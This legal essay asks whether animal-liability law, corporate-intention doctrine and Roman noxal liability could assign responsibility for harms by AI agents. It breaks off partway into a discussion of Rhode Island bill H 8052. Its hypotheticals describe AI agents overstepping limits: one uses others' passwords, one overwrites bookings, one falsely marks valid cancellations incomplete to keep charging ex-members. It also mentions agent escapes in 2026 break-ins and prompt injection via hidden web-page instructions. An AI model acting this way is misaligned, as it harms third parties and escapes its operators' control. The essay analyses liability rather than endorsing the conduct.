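In *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), an English Queen's Bench case, a small dog frightened some circus elephants at a funfair. The elephants ran over a booth and severely injured one of the couple who worked there. The elephant Bullu was tame, but Justice Devlin treated her as if she were wild and held the circus liable. He wrote that if someone woke in the night to find an escaped tiger on the bed and had a heart attack, it would not matter that the tiger's intentions "were quite amiable". He thought it impracticable to bring ideas of mens rea and malevolence into cases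 about animals.

In the Canadian case *Lewis v. Oeming* (Alberta Court of Queen's Bench, 1983), a tiger raised by hand at a game farm mauled a young worker who had opened its enclosure at night to fetch a cap. The worker's lawyer blamed other employees, who had been teasing the tiger with branches. The judge replied that there was "no way of knowing what was going on in the tiger's mind" and decided the case on what the people had done. The worker lost because the farm had kept the tiger in a safe enclosure and he had let himself in.

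### Dangerous species and known tendencies

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* (1971) sorts animals by species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults either are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or are likely to cause severe damage if they cause any. The keeper of a dangerous animal such as a tiger, meaning anyone who owns or possesses it, is liable for any damage it does, however carefully he kept it and whatever he knew about it.

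For dogs, horses and other domestic species, the keeper is liable only on three conditions:

- The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- The danger came from characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or have only "at particular times or in particular circumstances".
- The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew of those characteristics.

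The Act also removed a question about the animal's mind. Under the older law, the owner of a domestic animal may have been strictly liable only if it had a "vicious" tendency to attack. In a case from the early 1960s, a walker lost her claim because the young horse that knocked her down was being playful.

The House of Lords considered the second condition in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in 1996, something terrified three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through two fences and ran more than a mile to a main road, where one crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The fencing was adequate and the owners had not been careless. The owners argued that the horse had behaved normally, because horses bolt when they are frightened enough. The Lords held them liable by three votes to two, according to Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses*. The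 majority reasoned that horses normally bolt only in particular circumstances, such as these.

This part of the Act does not cover a danger that is always present in every animal of a species. *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, a summary of the case, quotes Lord Nicholls's example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury may be severe, but it is caused by the cow's weight, and all cows are heavy all the time. A rule for AI copied from this part of the Act might likewise not cover the kinds of false statements that every language model sometimes makes.

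English courts have also had to decide what a keeper must know to be liable. Oxford University Press' *Animals* describes a case in which a keeper was liable for a rearing horse that had never been known to rear. The law firm Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* explains that it is enough to know that horses in general rear at certain times. But the keeper must know what sets the behavior off. In a 2021 appeal, a horse had reared and fallen on its rider, probably because its heart or circulation failed. The keeper knew that disobedient horses rear but not that dying ones do, and the rider lost, according to *'Reining in' Mirvahedy v Henley* by Kennedys, the firm that acted for the keeper.

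The American rules are similar. Under the third Restatement, whose text appears in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. The owner of any other animal is strictly liable only if they know or have "reason to know" that it has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, and the harm results from that tendency. About half the states make dog owners strictly liable for bites regardless of what they knew.

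American law has been less strict than English law about harm unconnected with an animal's dangerous nature. The second Restatement describes a bear that escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, where a careful driver runs into it. The bear's owner is liable only if he was careless, because the strict liability rule exists to protect people from mauling. Under England's Animals Act, he would be liable for any damage the bear caused.

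Simons (2009) gives the best explanation of these rules in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*. People who keep tigers expose their neighbors to a danger the neighbors do not impose on them, whereas ordinary dog owners impose much the same small risk on one another. Tiger keepers also get a benefit their neighbors do not share. Simons admits that benefits are hard to compare, since the owner of a normally peaceful dog also enjoys company that the person it bites does not.

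Under the third Restatement, people who approach an animal for their own benefit, such as zoo visitors and vets, have to prove carelessness. If an AI rule had the same exception, paying customers like the dental practice would have to prove carelessness, but strangers like Hugging Face would not. Hugging Face would still have to show physical harm.

None of these reasons depends on what the animal wants. The operator of an AI agent has exposed strangers to an unusual risk for the operator's own benefit, whether the agent has no intentions or intends everything it does. The rule therefore holds in either case, and Devlin's tiger shows that applying it does not require deciding which is true.

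### Test results as a known tendency

Krook suggests adapting the Animals Act to AI agents, with the user as keeper, but notes that a user may be unable to know about rare, random misbehavior. This is a problem only under the Act's rule for domestic species. The rule for dangerous species does not require knowledge, although Krook writes as though it does. The developer's test results are a more natural place to look for knowledge of such misbehavior.

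Suppose a developer gives an office agent 400 test tasks in which a login has expired. In 12 of them, the agent searches shared files for someone else's password and uses it. It never does this when the login works. A letting agency then uses the agent to arrange repairs. When the agency's login to a plumber's booking system expires, the agent finds the plumber's password in an old email, logs in and overwrites a week of appointments.

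Suppose also that a statute applies the Act's rule for domestic species to AI agents, covers lost data, and counts both the developer and the agency as keepers. English courts read "likely" to mean "reasonably to be expected". A 3% rate may meet that test if thousands of customers have logins that expire. Alternatively, the plumber can argue that any damage was likely to be severe. The agent uses other people's passwords only when a login has expired, just as horses bolt only when frightened. The developer knew this from its tests, and it doesn't matter that this copy of the agent had never done it before. But if a garbled invoice had caused the behavior, and no test had covered garbled invoices, the developer could rely on the case of the dying horse.

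Who is liable then depends on what the developer did with its tests and on how much knowledge the law requires.

| What the law requires | Developer never tested | Developer kept the result private | Developer published the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge (Animals Act, domestic species) | Nobody | Developer | Developer, and the agency if it read the result |
| Knowledge or reason to know (Restatement) | Developer, if other evidence gave it reason to know | Developer | Developer, and probably the agency |
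| No knowledge (dangerous species) | Both | Both | Both |

Publishing the result hardly changes the developer's liability, because the developer already knew about the tendency. It makes the plumber's case easier to prove, but his lawyer could probably have obtained the result through the court anyway. The agency's position changes more, since it now knows about the tendency, or could easily have known. Publication may help the developer against a customer that reads the warning and uses the agent anyway, because that customer may have accepted the risk, which is a defence under the Act. The plumber did not accept the risk, so this defence would not apply to his claim.

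The more serious problem, shown in the first column, is that a rule requiring actual knowledge rewards a developer for not testing. The Restatement's "reason to know" standard weakens that incentive, and a rule that ignores knowledge removes it. Legislators who want developers to look for dangerous behavior should therefore avoid copying the Animals Act's rule for dogs and horses. Under a rule like the dog-bite statutes, the developer would be liable for the plumber's loss whether or not it had tested, so testing would be worthwhile because it helps prevent such losses.

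### The tiger comparison

After the 2026 break-ins, Jack Nelson of Ivanti compared the companies to someone who owns a tiger and puts no lock on its cage. The owner did not intend what the tiger did but knew it was possible, and so is responsible for the missing lock. Nelson told Tucker he might not go so far as to call the models tigers without locks, but that the comparison was probably a decent way to think about them.

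The law on tigers is harsher than this comparison suggests. Nelson argues that the owner was careless because the lock was missing, but keepers of wild animals are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals", according to Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2003), an instruction that California judges give to juries. If the law treated OpenAI's agents as wild animals, better containment would not have been a defence. The company would also have remained their keeper while they were inside Hugging Face's systems, because under the Animals Act the last keeper of an escaped animal stays responsible until somebody else becomes its keeper. Someone who holds the animal only to prevent damage or to return it does not become its keeper, so Hugging Face could have captured a running agent to stop the attack without becoming responsible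 for what the agent did next.

As with abnormally dangerous activities, whether an AI agent is more like a tiger or a dog depends on how broadly a court draws the category. *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), a Washington State Court of Appeals case about a ram, quotes a Restatement comment that courts might one day consider particular genders of a species separately if they are unusually dangerous for that species. The Animals Act counts a sub-species or variety as a species, and courts seem to treat dog breeds this way. A legislature could draw a similarly narrow category for AI by treating as dangerous any model that scores above a set level on a standard test of hacking ability.

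### Whether AI agents are enough like animals

Several writers would extend the law on animals to machines. Schaerer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. This is milder than the rule for tigers, since an owner who supervised the machine properly would owe nothing. Kate Darling, who studies how people interact with robots, also compared robots to animals in *The New Breed*. According to *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022), the comparison is attractive because it avoids disputes about definitions and levels of autonomy.

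Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals, though they agree that the makers and owners of robots should pay. They argue that a dog's owner trains a natural creature, while humans create every part of a robot and fully understand its circuits. A critic published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects on similar grounds to comparing machines with dogs.

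In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher replies that breeders have shaped domestic animals for generations, and that engineering teams build robots from parts and software that no single member fully understands. His reply is even stronger for language models, whose developers cannot explain much of what training produces. But Johnson and Verdicchio are right that a developer has far more influence over a model than a farmer has over a horse. That is a reason to hold the developer liable as well as the keeper, although the law on animals rarely holds breeders liable.

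Danaher also discusses the neuroscientist José Delgado, who stopped a charging bull by sending radio signals to electrodes in its brain. The law does not require farmers to fit such electrodes, and Danaher thinks this is mainly because it would be cruel. How much control the law can demand of a keeper therefore depends partly on what people owe the animal. Few people currently think it cruel to make an operator install an off switch in an AI system, but the comparison with animals would become less useful to regulators if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own.

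An owner whose Alsatian bites a postman learns something about that dog but little about other Alsatians. With an AI model, if one copy steals a password, every operator has reason to expect the same from its own copy, so the "known tendency" of an individual becomes the tendency of the whole product line. But because operators give their copies different tools, instructions and stored memories, a court would have to ask whether the tendency came from the model or from one operator's additions.

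A developer can change a model's behavior through a remote update, so an operator who knew the old version's tendencies may be wrong about the new one. A breeder cannot change a dog's behavior this way after selling it. A statute could make the developer liable for tendencies that appeared with an update until the developer has told operators about them.

Control of an AI agent is also usually shared. The developer may run the model on its own servers while an operator sells access and a user sets the task. The Animals Act can accommodate this because an animal can have several keepers at once, and any of them may be liable. But the Act has no rule for dividing damages among them, and a user who asks an agent to book a holiday has little control over the underlying model. It would be more sensible to limit keepers to those who can inspect, restrict or shut down the system.

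Unlike animals, AI agents follow detailed instructions. A person who sets a dog on a neighbor commits battery, which depends on that person's intention, and the same approach works for someone who tells an agent to do harm. A stranger might also hide an instruction in a web page that makes somebody else's agent harm a third party. The Animals Act gives a keeper no defense when a stranger provoked the damage. Its defenses apply only when the injured person was wholly at fault, accepted the risk or was trespassing. If the same rule applied to AI agents, keepers would have to pay for such attacks, which would give them a reason to choose agents that resist them. A keeper might object that animals don't follow written instructions from strangers, and that the attack exploited the developer's design. This is a good reason to let the keeper recover the money from the developer, but not to leave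 the victim uncompensated.

### Roman owners, animals and slaves

Roman law applied the same remedy to harm done by animals and by enslaved people. If an ox gored a neighbor, its owner had to pay for the damage or hand over the ox, and the owner of an enslaved man who stole from the neighbor had to pay the penalty or hand over the man. Lawyers call this noxal liability, from *noxa*, the Latin for harm.

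The jurist Ulpian explained that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason. That explanation did not fit the enslaved man. The Romans regarded him as a wrongdoer in his own right, since the victim could sue him in person if his owner freed him before the case came to court. His owner nevertheless had the same choice as the owner of the ox, so making owners pay also worked for beings that everyone knew had intentions. A charge of theft was still not neutral about intentions, because the court had to find that the enslaved man had intended to steal.

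Noxal liability was a reasonably effective way to compensate victims, and it gave owners a reason to supervise. But it was indefensible because it treated a human being as property that one owner could use to settle a debt to another. The injustice lay in the ownership on which the rule depended. If AI systems ever came to matter morally, a liability rule that gave the right results would likewise not be evidence that anyone was entitled to own them.

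Some writers on AI focus more on Roman business law. An owner could give an enslaved person a *peculium*, a fund to trade with. As *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, the owner was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for deals connected with it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a "digital peculium", under which AI agents would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) answers that the long-discarded law of slavery is not the strongest argument for such funds, and that legal systems can create them today without relying on it.

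Both Roman rules limited what the owner could lose, and similar limits for AI could leave victims undercompensated. An owner who surrendered the wrongdoer lost at most that person's value to him. This rule would be absurd for AI because a company facing a $2 million claim could hand over one copy of a model and keep the rest. If liability were instead limited to a fund of $50,000, the same victim would be left $1.95 million short.

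*How to Count AIs* (2026), which favors running capable agents through limited-liability companies, argues that making the human pay has no deterrent effect if the human had no practicable way to prevent the harm. The paper overlooks Shavell's point that an operator can also run the agent less often, or not at all.

### Lending a car and using an innocent agent

In *Southern Cotton Oil v. Anderson* (1920), Florida's supreme court held that a car is a "dangerous instrumentality", so an owner who lets somebody else drive it is liable for that driver's negligence, even if the owner was not careless in choosing the driver. The driver plainly has intentions and is liable too, but the owner chose to let that person drive and is often better able to pay. Florida has since capped what individuals owe when they lend a car, and a 2005 federal law protects rental companies that were not at fault themselves.

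An AI agent could take the place of either the car or the driver. Suppose an accounting firm lends its agent to a client, who carelessly tells it to delete duplicates in a folder shared with a supplier, and the supplier loses its invoices. If the agent is like the car, the client is the careless driver and the firm pays as the owner, so no court needs to consider the agent's mind.

If the client's instruction was sensible and the agent carried it out badly, the agent is more like the driver. The supplier then has to show that the agent was negligent, but software owes nobody a duty of care. A legislature could solve this by telling courts to compare the agent's conduct with a careful person's. The rule should also cover conduct worse than negligence, because otherwise the firm could argue that its agent deleted the invoices on purpose, and the court would have to decide whether it had.

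Criminal law has a rule for people who use someone else to commit a crime. In an 1840 English case, Catherine Michael gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby did not need it and left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld Michael's murder conviction. The child was an "innocent agent", so the law treated the act as Michael's own, even though the poison had not reached the baby as she had planned.

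The rule does not apply when the person in the middle is responsible for his own choice. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the user was an informed adult who freely chose to inject the drug.

If an AI agent has no intentions, an extortionist who sends it into a hospital's billing system is in Michael's position, because the agent is only an instrument, like the laudanum. He is in the same position if the agent has intentions but no responsibility, because a five-year-old can also act on purpose. The rule would fail only if the agent were responsible for its choice, as Kennedy's customer was. The extortionist would then ordinarily be guilty of helping or encouraging the agent's crime, but software cannot commit a crime under present law,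 so his lawyer could argue that there was no crime to help with.

Federal law in the United States largely closes this gap. A person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if he had done it himself, if the act would have been an offence had he done it. The statute does not require the one who carries out the act to be innocent. The sender could still argue that he did not cause the act because the agent freely chose it, but he would have to explain why he had asked for it.

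## How the law attributes intention to companies

According to *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, a summary of the case, the Scottish judge Lord Reid said in 1971 that "a living person has a mind which can have knowledge or intention", but that a company has neither a mind nor hands and must act through living people. Courts had still been convicting companies of crimes that require intention for decades by then. They use several methods to attribute intention to a company, and some of these fit a company's AI agent much better than others.

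Suppose a gym chain with 150 branches lets members cancel through an online form. Dana, a clerk in the billing office, marks valid cancellations as "incomplete", so the chain keeps charging those people. Over six months, 4,000 former members pay an extra $40 each, a total of $160,000. Nobody told Dana to do this, but her team earns a bonus when the chain loses less revenue to cancellations. If it is a crime to deliberately charge someone for a membership you know they have cancelled, Dana is guilty. Whether the chain is also guilty depends on the method the court uses to attribute intention to companies.

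### Borrowing one person's state of mind

In American federal law, the chain is guilty because Dana is. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The Supreme Court applied it to crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railway's managers had paid illegal rebates on shipments of sugar. As *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* recounts, the Court held that companies can be charged with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents" who act within their authority. Handling cancellations was Dana's job, and she acted at least partly for the chain's benefit. The chain would usually be guilty even though its handbook forbade what she did.

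English law has been far more reluctant to blame a company for what its junior staff do. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones, and a customer had to pay the full price. The store's manager had not checked the shelf. The offence did not require intention, but Tesco had a defence if "another person" was at fault and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The Lords accepted the defence, holding that the manager of one of Tesco's several hundred stores was "another person" rather than the company itself.

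On this approach, only the people who are the company's "directing mind and will" count as the company. Later courts applied the test to deliberate wrongdoing. According to LCCSA's *R v St Regis Paper Co Ltd* (2011), a case note from a London solicitors' association, the Court of Appeal held that a paper company could not be guilty of making false entries in environmental records on the basis of its technical manager's dishonest intentions. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* explains that even a director qualifies only with full discretion over the relevant function. The gym chain is therefore not guilty of what Dana did, but a company with a single gym could be guilty if its owner processed cancellations herself and did the same.

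Parliament has since widened the test. A 2023 statute made companies guilty of economic crimes that their senior managers commit. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, extends this to all offences, and a good compliance program is no defence, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). The 2023 statute defines a senior manager as an individual who plays a significant role in managing all or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. Dana is not a senior manager, but if the head of billing for all 150 branches had told her to do it, the chain would probably be guilty, whatever its directors knew.

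### Adding up what employees know

A company can avoid liability under these rules if no single person knows enough to be guilty. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 from a branch of the Bank of New England. He used several checks each time, each for less than $10,000. The bank had a duty to report cash withdrawals above that amount but did not report his. Some employees knew about the withdrawals, and others knew about the duty.

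The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1987. Without a rule like this, managers could protect a company by dividing work so that nobody saw all of it. But Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that courts have used the doctrine only occasionally.

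Suppose Dana had honestly misread the forms. The website team knows that the 4,000 members completed them, and the payments team knows that the chain is still charging the same accounts. Together, these facts mean that the chain knows it is charging people who have cancelled. But the crime also requires the chain to charge them deliberately. Nobody in either team has that aim, and combining the teams' innocent purposes doesn't create it.

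A company with 50,000 employees "knows" a great deal that nobody in it could put together. The Bank of New England court partly addressed this problem. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a bank's willfulness could also appear from its "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. This test suits large companies better because it depends on how the organization behaved instead of what each employee knew. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, criticizes the law for applying one doctrine of knowledge to all companies, whatever their size or industry.

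### Reading intention from culture and systems

Australia's Criminal Code goes further. A court must attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offence. One way to prove this is to show that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance". Culture includes any "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice", according to a guide from the Attorney-General's Department. A prosecutor could point to the gym chain's bonus scheme and to a complaints desk that sent every former member the same letter.

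The Australian law professor Elise Bant has developed a more general theory called systems intentionality. Companies have no natural minds, so they pursue their purposes through systems of conduct, policies and practices. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that these systems are the company's state of mind as well as evidence of it. A system exists to produce coordinated conduct, so a company that runs one intends at least that conduct. Whether it also intends a particular result depends on how the system works. Because a system rarely succeeds by accident, a court can presume that the company knows the features that make the system work.

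Bant illustrates this with a cook who follows a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, whether the batter is mixed by a food processor or by a helper, even one who folds in the flour out of spite, mistakenly believing this will ruin the cake. If the cook claims to be making a classic cake but produces pancakes, an observer would naturally conclude that the cook meant to make pancakes. The cook can still prove a mistake, for example by showing that the food processor broke down or that a relative sabotaged the mixture. That becomes very difficult if the cook keeps producing pancakes and changes nothing.

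The gym chain's first month of wrongful charges could be a mistake. By the sixth month, managers have seen the revenue and the complaints and changed nothing. Bant would say that the chain now intends to charge people who have cancelled, whatever Dana was thinking.

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, partly endorsed the theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. It knew that some people were enrolling without realizing it or were unsuited to the courses, but it still removed two safeguards, a phone call to confirm each enrolment and a practice of withdrawing students who never took part. The college claimed and kept about $54 million for such students, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*.

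All seven judges held that the college had acted unconscionably. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* notes that they did so without evidence that its decision makers wanted the students to suffer. Justice Michelle Gordon adopted Bant's approach and wrote that companies "'think' and act through systems". Justice James Edelman reached a similar position through his own reasoning. The legal scholar Ben Chester Cheong says two more judges supported Gordon's reasoning, but Bant calls that only arguable.

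The decision does not establish that a company can commit an intentional crime when no human in it had the intention. The college broke a consumer law against unconscionable conduct, and people had decided to remove the safeguards. Edelman also described systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant thinks that is too narrow, because a practice can develop without anyone's approval and executives could then claim they didn't know about it.

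Bant's approach creates a problem in criminal cases, where the prosecutor normally has to prove the mental element. Requiring the company to prove that it made a mistake reverses that burden, and a jury might convict a company of deliberate wrongdoing when it was only badly organized. The result also depends on how a court describes the system. The gym chain would say that its system exists to collect fees, while the prosecutor would say that it exists to collect fees from people who have left. Evidence of what managers learned and what they did next is the best protection against both problems.

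### Replacing Dana with an AI agent

Suppose the chain replaces Dana with an AI agent and tells it to reduce the revenue lost to cancellations. The agent finds that marking valid forms "incomplete" does this very well. No employee notices at first.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has warned for years that, because the law defines corporate misconduct in terms of employee misconduct, companies will become harder to hold liable as algorithms take over employees' work (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). *Respondeat superior* requires a guilty employee, and in such cases there is none. Under the English rules, the agent is neither a directing mind nor an "individual" who could be a senior manager, even if it runs billing for the whole chain.

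Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, seems more promising. A large organization is guilty if someone who performs services for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, the company need not have intended or known about the fraud. But someone must have committed the underlying offence, and fraud requires dishonesty. The chain would therefore have to show that its procedures were reasonable if Dana did it, but may never have to if the agent did, because software cannot commit an offence.

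Courts or legislatures could close the gap by treating what the agent did, "knew" or "intended" as the chain's own. Diamantis proposes a version of this in *Employed Algorithms*, where a company employs an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. The company is then liable just as if the algorithm were a human employee. The chain chose the agent's instructions and kept the $160,000, so it passes both tests.

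This works well for conduct. Diamantis, in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, argues that companies are as well placed to correct their algorithms as their employees, which is true whether or not an algorithm has a mind. But *respondeat superior* makes the chain guilty of an intentional crime by attributing Dana's intention to it. With the agent, there may be no intention to attribute, and if there is one, the court must work out what it was. Gervais and Nay argue that existing doctrines of attribution can already connect an AI system's conduct to the people behind it, but this approach also needs a rule for when to treat that conduct as intentional. In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges relied on the programmer's knowledge, which would not help here because no programmer knew of the tactic.

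Diamantis's other proposal, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, makes the algorithm part of the company's own mind. It draws on the thesis that a mind can include outside aids such as a calculator or a card index. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who introduced the thesis in 1998, imagined a man with memory loss who writes addresses in a notebook. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for other people, so its contents are part of what he believes, even though nobody thinks the notebook itself believes anything.

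The gym's agent could therefore be part of the chain's mind without having a mind of its own. The proposal is harder to defend if the agent does have intentions, because it then seems more like a colleague than a notebook, and a colleague's plans are not ordinarily part of anyone else's mind. Clark and Chalmers allowed that one person's mental states might be partly made up of another person's, so the proposal could still be right, but it would need a different defence, which a defendant could dispute.

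*Operational Agency*, a 2026 paper by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, proposes that courts use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the humans responsible for it. The system's goal-directedness stands in for intent, its ability to predict stands in for foresight, and its safeguards stand in for the standard of care. A graph of who influenced what helps the court divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang deny that AI systems are culpable and describe their framework as a legal fiction for identifying the human choices behind a system.

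The framework is most useful for judging whether a company took enough care. If the chain gave the agent no rule against charging people whose forms were complete, a court can see the omission and ask who was responsible for it. The framework is much weaker as evidence of intention. The agent's persistence shows that it was directed at revenue, which every business wants, but not that anyone at the chain wanted to take money from former members. The same difficulty arises in the paper's own example, in which a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends and the system launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The more inventive the system is in carrying out such a request, the less its conduct reveals about what the user wanted.

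Under Bant's approach, the court examines the chain's own conduct, so it does not need to attribute anyone else's intention to the chain. It looks at what the chain instructed the agent to do, what it measured and rewarded, what checks it left out and how it responded to complaints. The agent's settings will not show tactics it learned in training, but the court can find the instruction to reduce lost revenue and identify the month when managers read the complaints and changed nothing.

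| Method | Dana did it | Agent without intentions | Agent with intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's intention counts | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if the law treats the agent as an employee |
| A directing mind's or senior manager's intention counts | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Employees' knowledge added together | Knowledge but no intention | Knowledge but no intention | Knowledge but no intention |
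| The company's system shows its intention | Guilty once managers let it continue | Guilty once managers let it continue | Guilty once managers let it continue |

In the third row, the two teams are assumed to hold the same pieces of information as before, and Dana's own knowledge is left out. If the agent alone held one of the pieces, a court would have to count the agent's "knowledge" to combine them, which would raise the dispute about AI minds again.

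The last row is both neutral and stable. Bant insists that code has no autonomy in decision-making, but her theory does not depend on this claim. An agent without intentions is like the food processor and an agent with them is like the spiteful helper, but the cook's intention is the same with either. Her examples of mistakes also cover both cases. The chain could show that its agent had malfunctioned or that the agent had worked against the chain's purposes. Either would count as an error in the system, provided the chain acted when it found out. OpenAI could probably use the same defence, because its enclosure was meant to prevent an escape.

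Australia's Criminal Code is less neutral than Bant's theory. The Code normally requires an employee, agent or officer to have carried out the forbidden act before a company's culture can be used to establish intention. A defendant could argue that software is none of these. A legislature that wanted the Code to cover AI could add the company's automated systems to that list without mentioning their states of mind.

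### Whether companies really have intentions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. They define an agent as something that has goals, represents how things are, and acts on those representations to achieve its goals. Their argument relies on a puzzle about voting, which three directors of the gym chain can illustrate.

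| | These members have cancelled | The chain is still charging them | The chain is charging people who have cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the three majority answers contradict one another. To act sensibly, the board has to give up one of them. It might settle the first two questions by vote and accept whatever follows from the answers. The board would then hold that the chain is charging people who have cancelled, although two of the three directors reject this. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes on a question can differ from those of most of its members, so people can learn something from a description of the group as an agent that they would not learn from a list of its members' opinions.

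Others think corporate intention is a useful fiction. Lord Reid used the word "fiction" for the personality the law gives a company, and the philosopher Manuel Velasquez has long argued that companies have intentions only in an "as if" sense. On this view, the board has followed a procedure for producing a statement, and only the directors believe anything. List and Pettit could answer that the procedure guides what the chain does next, which is what beliefs do. The two sides would then disagree about whether playing that role is enough to count as believing, and there is a similar disagreement about AI systems.

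In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares AI systems to companies, since both can be goal-directed agents that are not human. He tentatively defends the idea that AI systems, like companies, could bear responsibility under certain conditions. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, quoted by Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) in *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further. He argues that since criminal law applies to companies, it would be unreasonable not to apply it to AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better than companies do.

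Hallevy's comparison overlooks why courts allowed companies to be punished. In 1909 the US Supreme Court reasoned that companies handled most business between the states, and that exempting them from punishment would leave Congress with no effective way to control that business. It did not claim that a railway resembled a person. In England, the House of Lords narrowed corporate liability and Parliament widened it again, but neither settled whether a company has a mind. In *Productivity Partners*, two judges ruled against the college while describing companies differently. Gordon wrote that companies "think" through their systems, while Edelman wrote that the law treats a company "as though" its system were a natural person.

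Corporate liability therefore shows that courts can apply rules about intention for a century while philosophers disagree about what has intentions. This supports only a limited conclusion about AI, because those rules depended on more than a legal fiction.

### People whom the law can question

In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years the law has given legal personality to things that are not human, including Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments, companies and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, however, can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human in the responsible position.

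The gym chain example shows what those officeholders contribute. If the chain is convicted, shareholders lose money and may dismiss the head of billing. A prosecutor can call her as a witness, and she risks prison if she lies. She can also explain why the bonus scheme existed. An AI agent can produce an explanation too, but it may not describe what led to its conduct, and the threat of a perjury charge has no force if the agent cannot be charged. The agent's records may be better evidence than her memory, but they cannot replace her as someone to hold responsible.

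Corporate attribution can still work as long as the chain employs people. A court infers the chain's intention from its billing system, fines the chain, and leaves its managers to correct the agent. Rajagopalan sorts deployments by whether one firm both builds and runs the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, or neither can be identified. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on all three. When the developer and deployer are unknown, each doctrine fails at a different point, but always because there is nobody to bear the responsibility. Bant's theory would also fail there, because it needs a company that the system belongs to.

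Rajagopalan's solution draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, a traceable history, and a way to suspend the agent. None of them requires a theory of what the agent wants. Similarly, a ship registry lets the victim of a collision find the ship's owner whether the collision was accidental or deliberate. Registration would help less against people who want to stay hidden, so its effectiveness would depend largely on whether banks, cloud providers and websites refused to deal with unregistered agents.

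Some companies may also come to have no human officers. Gervais and Nay point out that several US states' laws allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Suppose an agent ran the gym chain this way. A court could still infer from the billing system that the chain meant to charge its former members, and could fine it. But if the agent had already spent the money, the court would have no manager to question and perhaps no assets to seize. Requiring every such company to name a human officer and carry insurance would give the 4,000 former members someone to pursue and a fund to recover their $40 from.

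## Treating an AI system's conduct as if a person had done it

A court could convict the gym chain only by finding that the chain itself, or someone who worked for it, had an intention. A legislature can avoid the need for that finding by asking what the law would call an AI agent's conduct if a person had done it. Ohm took this approach informally when he told senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". By then, members of Rhode Island's legislature had twice tried to turn the same idea into a rule.

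### Rhode Island's bill H 8052

Lauren Carson and three other state representatives introduced H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), in February 2026. Under its main clause, a developer would have to pay for an injury, however careful it had been, on two conditions:

- The AI system caused the injury by conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it.
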